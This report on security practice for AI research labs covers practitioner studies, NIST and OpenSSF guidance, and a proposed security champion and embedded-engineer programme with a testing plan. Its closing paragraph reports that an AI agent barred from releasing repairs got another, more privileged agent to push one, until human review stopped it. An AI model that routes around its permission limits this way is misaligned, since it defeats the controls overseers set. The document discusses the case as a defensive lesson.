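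In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a small interview study by Bieringer and colleagues, practitioners often didn't clearly distinguish attacks on models from other security problems. The two need different defences. Encrypting the training data, for example, doesn't help if somebody poisoned it before the company downloaded it.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, investigated why companies didn't defend their models. They found a lack of educational resources, which fits the usual explanation of missing knowledge. They also found that institutions gave practitioners little motivation, that practitioners couldn't adequately assess their own risk, and that their organisations' structures and goals favoured other work. The developers in the penetration-test study faced similar obstacles, so a security course for researchers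 would probably solve only part of the problem.

#### What newer work adds

Kakkad and colleagues surveyed professionals about attacks on models and found that those with security education or work experience were more concerned (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035). A background in machine learning had no statistically significant link with concern.

The survey only weakly supports the older findings. It had just 12 participants, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. It also tested six relationships, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, which neither security result meets. Only two participants had no work experience in machine learning, so the survey provides little evidence about whether that experience matters.

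The survey by Digregorio and colleagues is more useful for everyday security because its questions were about loading a model. Participants looked at short pieces of code and rated how comfortable they would be running them, without knowing that the survey was about security.

| | Keras, safe mode off | Keras, safe mode on | PyTorch, weights-only setting off | PyTorch, weights-only setting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
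| Average comfort, out of 10 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Worried about hidden code, out of 53 people | 44 | 8 | 28 | 13 |

The Keras answers partly contradict the older view that awareness is low. Most participants recognised that a model file could run hidden code when safe mode was off. Few worried about this when it was on, although the same paper shows several ways around it. The name "safe mode" may have prompted some of both the concern and the trust. In PyTorch, where the risky setting has a less obvious name, only about half worried about hidden code.

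Nearly three quarters of respondents said that a site such as Hugging Face, with its built-in scanners, would make them more comfortable. A lesson on the limits of safety labels might be more useful to them than another warning that model files can be dangerous.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) examines the security problems that developers of AI projects discuss on community platforms. Nguyen and colleagues report that concerns about outside components recur in these discussions. The posts are closer to daily work than interview questions about poisoning, but people can only post about problems they have noticed.

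#### Who took part

| Study | Participants | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields; no start-ups | Attacks on models |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 72 or 83 practitioners (later papers disagree) | Awareness of security and privacy, including attacks on models |
| *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* | 15 practitioners, roughly half with a security background | Attacks on models |
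| Mink and colleagues | 21 practitioners | Barriers to defending models |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals in security, privacy or machine learning | Attacks on models |
| Digregorio and colleagues | 53 people from industry and universities who had loaded or shared models | Loading model files |

The industry studies mainly describe ordinary companies that use machine learning, not the frontier laboratories that train the most capable models. Only two of the 28 organisations Kumar and colleagues interviewed built their systems from scratch, and 10 relied on ready-made services from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. A frontier researcher may know far more about attacks on models than staff at these companies, but may have access to weights that are much more valuable to a thief. The older interviews also predate the large language models that many researchers now work on.

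Most of the studies also barely cover stolen logins, exposed keys or access to colleagues' files. A researcher who can explain poisoning in detail may still leave an access key in a notebook.

### What NIST adds for AI models

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024) is an AI supplement to NIST's general framework for secure software. The supplement, Special Publication 800-218A, covers gathering data and designing, training and evaluating models, so it applies to much of the work before a release. It does not cover running the finished system.

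The supplement adds several tasks to the general framework. Companies should continuously monitor their development environments for suspicious activity, protect training data and weights from theft and tampering, and check data for signs of poisoning before using it. They should also record where the data came from, or note that they don't know.

Booth and colleagues recommend giving people only indirect access to model weights, and suggest that companies consider preventing all human access. A researcher who only needs a model's answers could send it questions through an internal service. But some researchers study or change the weights themselves, and the supplement doesn't explain how they would work under these restrictions.

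Booth and colleagues give high priority to checking and scanning models from outside, but low priority to safer file formats for models. Experiments by Digregorio and colleagues suggest that a company shouldn't rely on either measure alone. Safer formats probably deserve a higher priority for a team that loads new models every week.

The supplement recognises that it is hard to track everything that goes into a set of weights. It tells companies to use secure practices as far as possible and to document the parts those practices don't cover. That documentation could help a research team by giving a security engineer at least a list of unprotected notebooks and old checkpoints to work through.

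Booth and colleagues describe what a company should do but mostly don't explain how. They don't mention notebooks, checkpoints or shared clusters. A checkpoint is a set of weights, so the rules on weights apply to it, but a company could easily secure the finished model and forget the earlier checkpoints.

### What the 2025 pipeline guide recommends

OpenSSF's guide fits research work more closely because experimentation is one of its nine stages. It recommends that researchers work in a secure environment, keep records that let others trace each experiment, and use version control and digital signatures to detect tampering. It warns that training scripts may be more valuable than the trained model. It lists tools for this stage, including one that checks notebooks for security problems.

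OpenSSF notes that ordinary code scanners may not recognise an insecure way of saving a model. If research code goes through the same pipeline as product code, the central security team would therefore have to add checks for machine learning.

The guide lists model theft as a threat during planning and when a finished model is serving users, but not during experimentation. In one of its examples, an attacker copies a model file from the server that runs it. Elsewhere it says that trained models need protection as intellectual property, but a company that used the threat list as a checklist might never look at its researchers' checkpoints.

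Both documents leave practical questions about the arithmetic experiment unanswered:

| Step | NIST's supplement | OpenSSF's guide | What the company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download a model, data and a library | Check their origin and scan them before use | Use trusted sources and scan libraries for known faults | Who does the checking when a researcher tries five models in an afternoon |
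| Write a notebook | Look for exposed passwords and keys in development environments | Use a notebook scanner | How to check notebooks that never enter the shared code |
| Run a job on the cluster | Separate environments and limit access | Work in a secure environment | Which colleagues' files the job may read |
| Save checkpoints | Protect all weights and limit human access | Sign models and track versions | How many checkpoints to keep, for how long, and who may copy them |
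| Share or publish the results | Provide signatures so that recipients can verify the model | Protect models from changes during transfer | Who may approve the publication of weights |

OpenSSF's guide includes a security specialist in every stage, alongside the data scientist during experimentation. It recommends bringing the specialist into the team "without impeding the development process", but some useful security measures will slow researchers down. The guide doesn't specify who should decide if, for example, the specialist wants two hours to examine a model that the researcher wants to load now.

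## How could champions and embedded engineers work in a machine-learning research team?

In a machine-learning research team, a security champion could help colleagues set up experiments safely, while embedded security engineers build tools that make the safe way of working the quickest. The central security team would still decide whether to copy or publish valuable model weights. AI labs have begun to place security staff closer to researchers, but none seems to have published results that show whether this works, so a lab that tries it should test it on its own teams.

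### What AI labs have disclosed

Security teams at AI labs can grow quickly. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish recalled that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had two part-time security staff in 2022, including Ladish. By the time of the talk, Ladish said, the team had grown to a few dozen and Anthropic planned to double it soon. Ladish had left in 2022 and so gave the later figures as an outsider, and the team has probably changed a good deal since the talk.

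Accounts from 2024 and 2025 suggest that some researchers were careless. The Washington Times (2024) reported on an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies. Insiders at labs that Gladstone didn't name told the firm that some people took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work, and that some ran experiments on laptops without proper supervision. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, the speaker said that researchers' own computers sometimes still held model weights, but expected labs to confine the weights to data centres.

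The labs have disclosed their current arrangements mostly in job advertisements. The most relevant is for Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer*, who works inside research teams, including those for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) and inference (running a trained one). Each project lasts about six months. The engineer tests whether the team could still do its work under extreme security, documents where the work breaks down, and keeps a register of the difficulties. Microsoft's security advisers similarly joined product teams for one project at a time.

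Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025), an advertisement updated in August 2026, describes an "embedded security owner" for product, infrastructure and research teams. But the engineer belongs to the application security team and advises several others, so the job is closer to that of a Netflix security partner. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) describes the aim of "expanding security ownership beyond the security team" through design advice and ready-made secure components. None of the three advertisements mentions security champions.

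OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security* describes a central team that works with research engineers to build security into the computing clusters. The team's principles include "enabling researchers and developers". Google DeepMind's advertisement *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team* is for a group that attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. The group's members work inside product teams, and the advertisement doesn't mention research teams.

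#### Plans and practice

A job advertisement describes the work a company has planned, and the actual work may turn out differently. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes how one of the company's security plans changed. In February 2026, Anthropic was considering a small mock research environment with isolated networks and physical security, partly to learn how much extreme security would reduce productivity. In May, it postponed the first phase from the middle of that month to the end of September to put the resources into other security improvements. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

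In October, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity. It had not focused on physical security. It had also begun adding some of the necessary controls to its real systems. The update doesn't include figures for the lost productivity or researchers' opinions of the environments.

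*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by the company's deputy security chief, Clinton, describes its software engineering in more detail. An AI tool now reviews project plans for security problems, which has saved most of the application security team's time. Teams can approve their own projects if the tool rates the risk low enough. Developers write code on remote machines where AI agents can connect only to approved internet addresses, and Clinton calls the move to these machines "relatively painless". The account describes actual practice, but it comes from the company and covers software development. Researchers who need to change a model's weights might find moving to such machines harder.

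Some companies disclose much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting model weights from criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

### Fewer people with access to weights

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, for *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report describes five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. Ladish guessed in 2024 that most labs were between levels 2 and 3.

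In a newsletter about the report, RAND said labs could immediately authorise fewer people to access weights, set up a programme against insider threats, and hire outsiders to simulate attacks. These are expert recommendations that RAND didn't test in a lab. Still, they affect how champions and embedded engineers should spend their time. Finding out which of 50 people don't need the weights is probably more useful than training all 50 to handle them carefully.

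RAND also found that most uses of model weights don't require full read access, which supports NIST's advice to give people only indirect access.

Research ideas are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and identifies 44 ways these could leak. An idea may be short enough to explain over lunch, and employees can give it away by accident in a conversation or a conference talk. The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means fewer people know the whole of a project.

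Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the two lowest levels of protection would add little burden, and that a normal company could probably achieve the third. The highest two could require isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Before a conference, a champion can remind a colleague which results are confidential. But dividing a research department into compartments would change everyone's work, so senior managers have to decide whether to do it.

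### The research champion

Adapting existing practices to AI has industry support. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told the US Congress that securing frontier AI "does not require starting from scratch", and named access controls, internal reviews and monitoring among the useful measures. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The testimony is about security controls and doesn't discuss champions.

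#### Why the champion should be a researcher

A champion has to judge whether colleagues need what they request. Suppose a researcher asks for a full copy of an unreleased model to study how it does arithmetic. A champion who has done similar work may know that the study only requires a record of the model's internal activity on a few hundred problems, which a service could provide. Someone without that experience might refuse the request and stop a good experiment, or approve it and put another copy of the weights at risk.

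Colleagues are also more likely to accept the suggestion from someone who has run such experiments. If the champion says the service gives the same results, the researcher can ask how they know and get a useful answer. Anthropic seems to have a similar concern about its security engineers, since it prefers candidates who know enough about machine-learning systems for "grounded conversations with researchers".

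The argument for choosing a respected researcher as champion rests on what the work requires and on Visma's experience that teams did more of the prescribed security work when the champion or manager had the authority to prioritize it. No study cited here compares champions who are respected researchers with those who aren't. The drawback is that the time of a lab's best researchers is the most valuable. A good candidate may be an experienced researcher who enjoys fixing the team's tools, even if someone else leads the team's biggest project.

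#### What replaces the release review

Because much research never reaches a release, the champion's work has to begin with the experiment:

| Stage | What the champion asks | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up an experiment | Does it need unreleased weights or private data, or would a public model do? | The team changes the set-up, or asks an embedded engineer for help |
| Requesting access | Who needs it, to what, and until when? | The request goes forward with an end date |
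| Bringing in outside code or models | Where did it come from, and does it have to run its own code? | The researcher uses it on an isolated machine until the checks finish |
| Sharing results | Does the notebook, paper or talk contain a key, weights or a confidential method? | The author removes it, or the central team decides whether to share it |

The champion can't ask these questions about every experiment. If each of eight researchers starts one experiment a day, the team starts 160 in 20 working days. At five minutes each, the questions would take more than 13 hours, most of the champion's monthly time. The champion should ask these questions when a project starts or when it needs new data, weights or access. Running the same code with a different setting doesn't need another conversation.

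### What the embedded engineers would build

Embedded engineers can make many of these conversations unnecessary. The most useful secure defaults for research would probably be these:

- **Temporary keys.** A researcher logs in and gets a key that works for 12 hours. If the key ends up in a notebook that the researcher emails to a colleague, a thief who finds it the following week can't use it. OpenAI's infrastructure security engineers build services that manage keys and control access.
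- **Separate permissions for each job.** A training job can open only its own project's data and weights.
- **A testing area for downloads.** Researchers can load an unfamiliar model immediately on a machine with no internet connection and no company files. Somebody who tries five models in an afternoon then needs a full check only for the one they want to move to the main cluster.
- **Safe ways to save and load models.** Anthropic's advertisement for a software security engineer includes "secure serialization", which means storing objects in a form that can't run hidden code when somebody opens the file.
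- **Expiry dates for checkpoints.** The cluster deletes them after 30 days, say, unless the team marks them as still in use.
- **A service for working with weights.** Researchers can question a model, record its internal activity or make approved changes without getting a copy of the weights. Anthropic's Security Labs engineers are building prototypes of this kind of access.

The size of the weights also makes theft easier to stop. RAND says the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. If each person could send no more than 10 gigabytes a day out of the cluster, someone copying a two-terabyte model would need 200 days. This limit wouldn't protect research ideas, which are small enough to send in an email.

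The engineers need to build these tools with the researchers who will use them. If a query takes ten minutes through the weights service but two seconds on a local copy, researchers will want the copy. An engineer who sits with the team may hear about the problem on the first day.

### Decisions about model weights

Some decisions about weights meet the conditions for independent review, since nobody can recall a stolen copy and the harm could fall on people outside the lab. A reasonable division would be:

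| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which experiments to run with the team's existing access | The researchers |
| Which checkpoints to keep within the normal time limit | The team, with its champion's advice |
| How to design a new tool for working with weights | The embedded engineer and the researchers |
| Who may read or copy raw weights, and for how long | The central security team |
| Whether weights or checkpoints may leave the protected cluster | The central security team |
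| Whether to grant an exception to a rule about weights | The central security team |
| Whether to publish weights | Senior managers, after a review by the central security team |

The embedded engineer should be able to recommend that someone get access to the model weights, but not approve it. The engineer works with the team every day and may also control the system that stores the weights. If one person can both approve and provide access, a thief who takes over that person's account can steal the weights without going through anyone else.

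The central team has to answer quickly, or researchers will look for a way around it. It could promise an answer within four working hours. If the teams that use unreleased weights send it 30 requests a month and each takes an hour, the work would take about a fifth of one specialist's month. The central team could then keep its promise as long as somebody is on duty to answer.

### A lab with 240 researchers

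A hypothetical lab has 240 researchers in 30 teams of eight. Six teams handle unreleased weights or run the computing cluster, and the other 24 mostly use public models and run small experiments.

The lab hires three embedded engineers for the six sensitive teams, so each engineer supports two teams with 16 researchers in total. The engineers report to the central security team, which protects them from some of the pressure of research deadlines. Each learns enough about another engineer's teams to cover for them during holidays. The other 24 teams each have a champion who spends a tenth of their time on security.

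| | Teams | Researchers | Security time, in full-time equivalents | New staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded engineers | 6 | 48 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Champions | 24 | 192 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 240 | 5.4 | 3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI advertise salaries of $266,000 to $485,000 for the security engineering jobs described above. Three engineers would cost about $0.8 million to $1.5 million a year, before shares and other benefits. Putting an engineer in every team would cost ten times as much, and the lab might not find 30 people who understand both security and machine-learning research.

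The lab has to review the list of sensitive teams regularly, because a team that trains small public models in January may get access to an unreleased one in June. That team should get help from an embedded engineer before the access begins.

#### A champion's month

At four hours a week, the champion has 16 hours in four weeks:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Discuss the set-up of four new projects, half an hour each | 2 |
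| Go through the team's access list and ask who still needs what | 2 |
| Look at 12 outside models or libraries that the automatic checks couldn't clear, 15 minutes each | 3 |
| Read the code or slides for two papers or talks before the authors share them | 2 |
| Answer colleagues' questions | 2 |
| Meet the other champions and an embedded engineer every two weeks, an hour each time | 2 |
| Learn about a recent attack or a new tool | 1 |
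| Deal with anything unexpected | 2 |
| **Total** | **16** |

In one such month, the champion might find that a former intern can still open the team's training data and ask the central team to remove the access. Three colleagues might complain that the testing area doesn't support a popular type of model, and the champion would pass the complaint on to the embedded engineer. A fourth colleague might want to publish a notebook that still contains a key. None of this takes long, but without a champion there may be nobody responsible for noticing these problems.

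### How the lab could test the programme

The lab could eventually give every team a champion, introducing them to groups of teams in random order and comparing the teams that have one with the teams still waiting.

The 24 teams would form four groups of six. For the first three months, nobody has a champion. One group then starts each quarter:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
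|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No | Champion | Champion | Champion | Champion |
| Group B | No | No | Champion | Champion | Champion |
| Group C | No | No | No | Champion | Champion |
| Group D | No | No | No | No | Champion |

Comparing teams within the same quarter matters because other things will change from one quarter to the next. Suppose the embedded engineers introduce temporary keys for the whole lab in quarter 3. In group B, which gets its champions that quarter, the average number of permanent keys per team falls from 20 to 6. In groups C and D, which have no champions yet, it falls from 20 to 8. The champions therefore probably account for only about 2 of the 14 keys removed per team in group B.

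The lab should not make the six sensitive teams wait for an engineer just to run an experiment. But it will probably hire its three engineers one at a time, so it could choose at random which pair of teams gets the first one. Comparing only three pairs would not prove much, but it would give the lab some idea of what the engineers change.

Even with 24 teams, the test would reliably detect only large effects. A team without a champion may also copy good habits from a team that has one, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. The lab can reduce this problem by putting teams that share a lot of code in the same group.

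#### What to measure

The lab can't use stolen models as its measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. Even if the 24 teams had one serious security incident of any kind per year, the lab would expect only about 1.25 in the whole 15 months. It needs to count things that happen more often:

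| Measure | How to count it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unused access removed | The share of permissions unused for 90 days that the team gives up | People may give up access and ask for it again a week later |
| Long-lived credentials | Keys that work for more than a day, in notebooks, code and shared drives | A scan misses keys on a personal laptop |
| Workarounds found | Inspectors look for copies of data or weights in unapproved places | Inspectors may look harder in some teams than in others |
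| Problems reported | Reports from researchers, including reports of their own mistakes | The number can rise because of more problems or because of better reporting |
| Research delay | Hours that researchers spend waiting for an approval or a repair | The figure looks low if researchers have stopped asking for approval |

The inspectors shouldn't know which teams have champions. The lab should also ask researchers in anonymous surveys how often they avoid the official process, since inspectors won't find everything.

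Small delays can take up more staff time than the programme itself. If new rules waste 1% of each researcher's time, the lab loses 2.4 full-time equivalents across 240 people, as much time as all the champions spend on security. The lab should decide before the test how much delay it will accept. Otherwise, managers can call any delay reasonable or excessive depending on whether they like the programme.

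#### Why more reports may be a good sign

A researcher who accidentally copies weights to the wrong folder can report the mistake, quietly delete the copy or leave it there. As with recorded vulnerabilities, the number of reports may rise simply because a champion makes reporting easier.

The lab can check this by planting harmless problems. For example, it could leave two fake keys in each team's shared files, with the managers' agreement, and count how many someone reports. In quarter 3, 12 teams have champions and 12 don't, so each half gets 24 fake keys. An invented result might look like this:

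| | Teams without champions | Teams with champions |
|---|---|---|
| Fake keys reported, out of 24 | 6 (25%) | 12 (50%) |
| Real problems reported per team | 5 | 8 |
| Estimated real problems per team | 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 | 8 ÷ 0.50 = 16 |
| Estimated problems that nobody reported | 15 | 8 |

Teams with champions report 60% more problems but probably have 20% fewer. The 20% figure is a rough estimate, because 24 fake keys are a small sample and a key in a shared file may be easier to notice than a bad permission. If reports rose while teams still reported 25% of the fake keys, the lab should worry that real problems had increased.

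None of this works if people get into trouble for reporting an honest mistake. One public reprimand could reduce reporting for months while making the lab's figures look better.

### Will researchers resist?

Some researchers will complain that security tools delay their work, and they will sometimes be right. The lab should treat these complaints as information about the tools, as Anthropic plans to do with its register of difficulties. A researcher who keeps weights on a laptop because the official service crashes every afternoon needs a better service as well as a reminder of the rule.

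Many of the defaults above should cause little resistance because they save time or go unnoticed. Researchers wait less if they can load an unfamiliar model in the testing area without getting approval first. Temporary keys are no trouble if the system renews them automatically during a long training job, but they will be very unpopular if a two-week job fails on the second day because its key expired.

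Thiergart and colleagues say that security standards for frontier AI need to be "productivity-optimised", but Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks suggest that this is difficult for the strongest protections. Even a respected champion can't remove a real conflict between security and research speed. Senior managers have to decide how much speed to give up, and they should tell researchers why.

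### Do champions have enough time?

Sixteen hours a month is enough for the tasks in the table only if the automatic checks clear most downloads. If the champion has to review 24 downloads instead of 12, the reviews take six hours instead of three and use up the time set aside for unexpected problems. The lab then has to improve the checks, give the champion more time or drop another task. Increasing the share of time for all 24 champions from a tenth to a fifth would take 4.8 full-time equivalents instead of 2.4.

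AI tools could take over some of the routine work. Clinton says that at Anthropic, new AI code reviewers start by posting comments for a person to approve, and are given more freedom once people trust them. People still check a sample of the automated approvals. A research lab could handle requests to use outside models the same way, leaving the unusual ones to the champion.

Research workloads are also uneven, so a champion may have no time for security in the three weeks before a conference deadline or during a large training run. The lab could pair champions from teams with different deadlines so they can cover for each other. If a champion regularly gets only one hour a week, the manager should either protect the other three hours or admit that the team has no working champion.

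### What if the insider is a champion?

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes insiders as one of the most significant risks for the theft of model weights. An employee, including a champion or an embedded engineer, might steal weights because they need money, secretly work for a foreign government or are acting out of conviction.

Champions shouldn't get extra access with the role. They can see who has permission to open a folder without being able to open it themselves. Embedded engineers need more access to do their work, so someone in the central team who doesn't work with them should review how they use it.

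Limiting access helps against dishonest employees as well as stolen logins. Suppose each of the 48 researchers in the six sensitive teams can copy weights alone, and each has a 1% chance a year of becoming a thief or losing control of their login:

| Who can copy weights | Chance a year that an attacker could do it |
|---|---|
| Any one of 48 people | 38% |
| Any one of 12 people | 11% |
| Any two of 12 people, acting together | 0.6% |

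The last figure, the chance that at least two of the 12 go wrong in the same year, is too low because it assumes that these events are independent. A determined attacker would target several people at once. Still, having fewer people and requiring two of them for each copy would help far more than another hour of training.

Champions also shouldn't investigate their colleagues. If researchers think the champion is watching them for the security department, they will stop mentioning their mistakes. The lab needs a separate insider-threat programme, and the champion should tell colleagues plainly what a champion would have to report to it.

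Labs also have to decide how thoroughly to check the people they trust with model weights. *AI Security Priorities* suggests either extending government security clearances to researchers in sensitive roles or using only parts of that process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence services. Such vetting is politically sensitive. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that US officials considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, until companies objected. A lab can reduce the number of people it needs to vet, whatever their nationality, by giving fewer people access.

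The insider may also be an AI agent. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that could investigate faults but wasn't allowed to release repairs. After an upgrade, it asked another agent, which could write code, to push the repair through. A human review stopped the change, as Anthropic had intended. In a research lab, an agent that runs experiments overnight could similarly get model weights from another agent with wider access. Each agent should have its own identity and permissions, and the champion's monthly access check should cover both the team's people and its agents.
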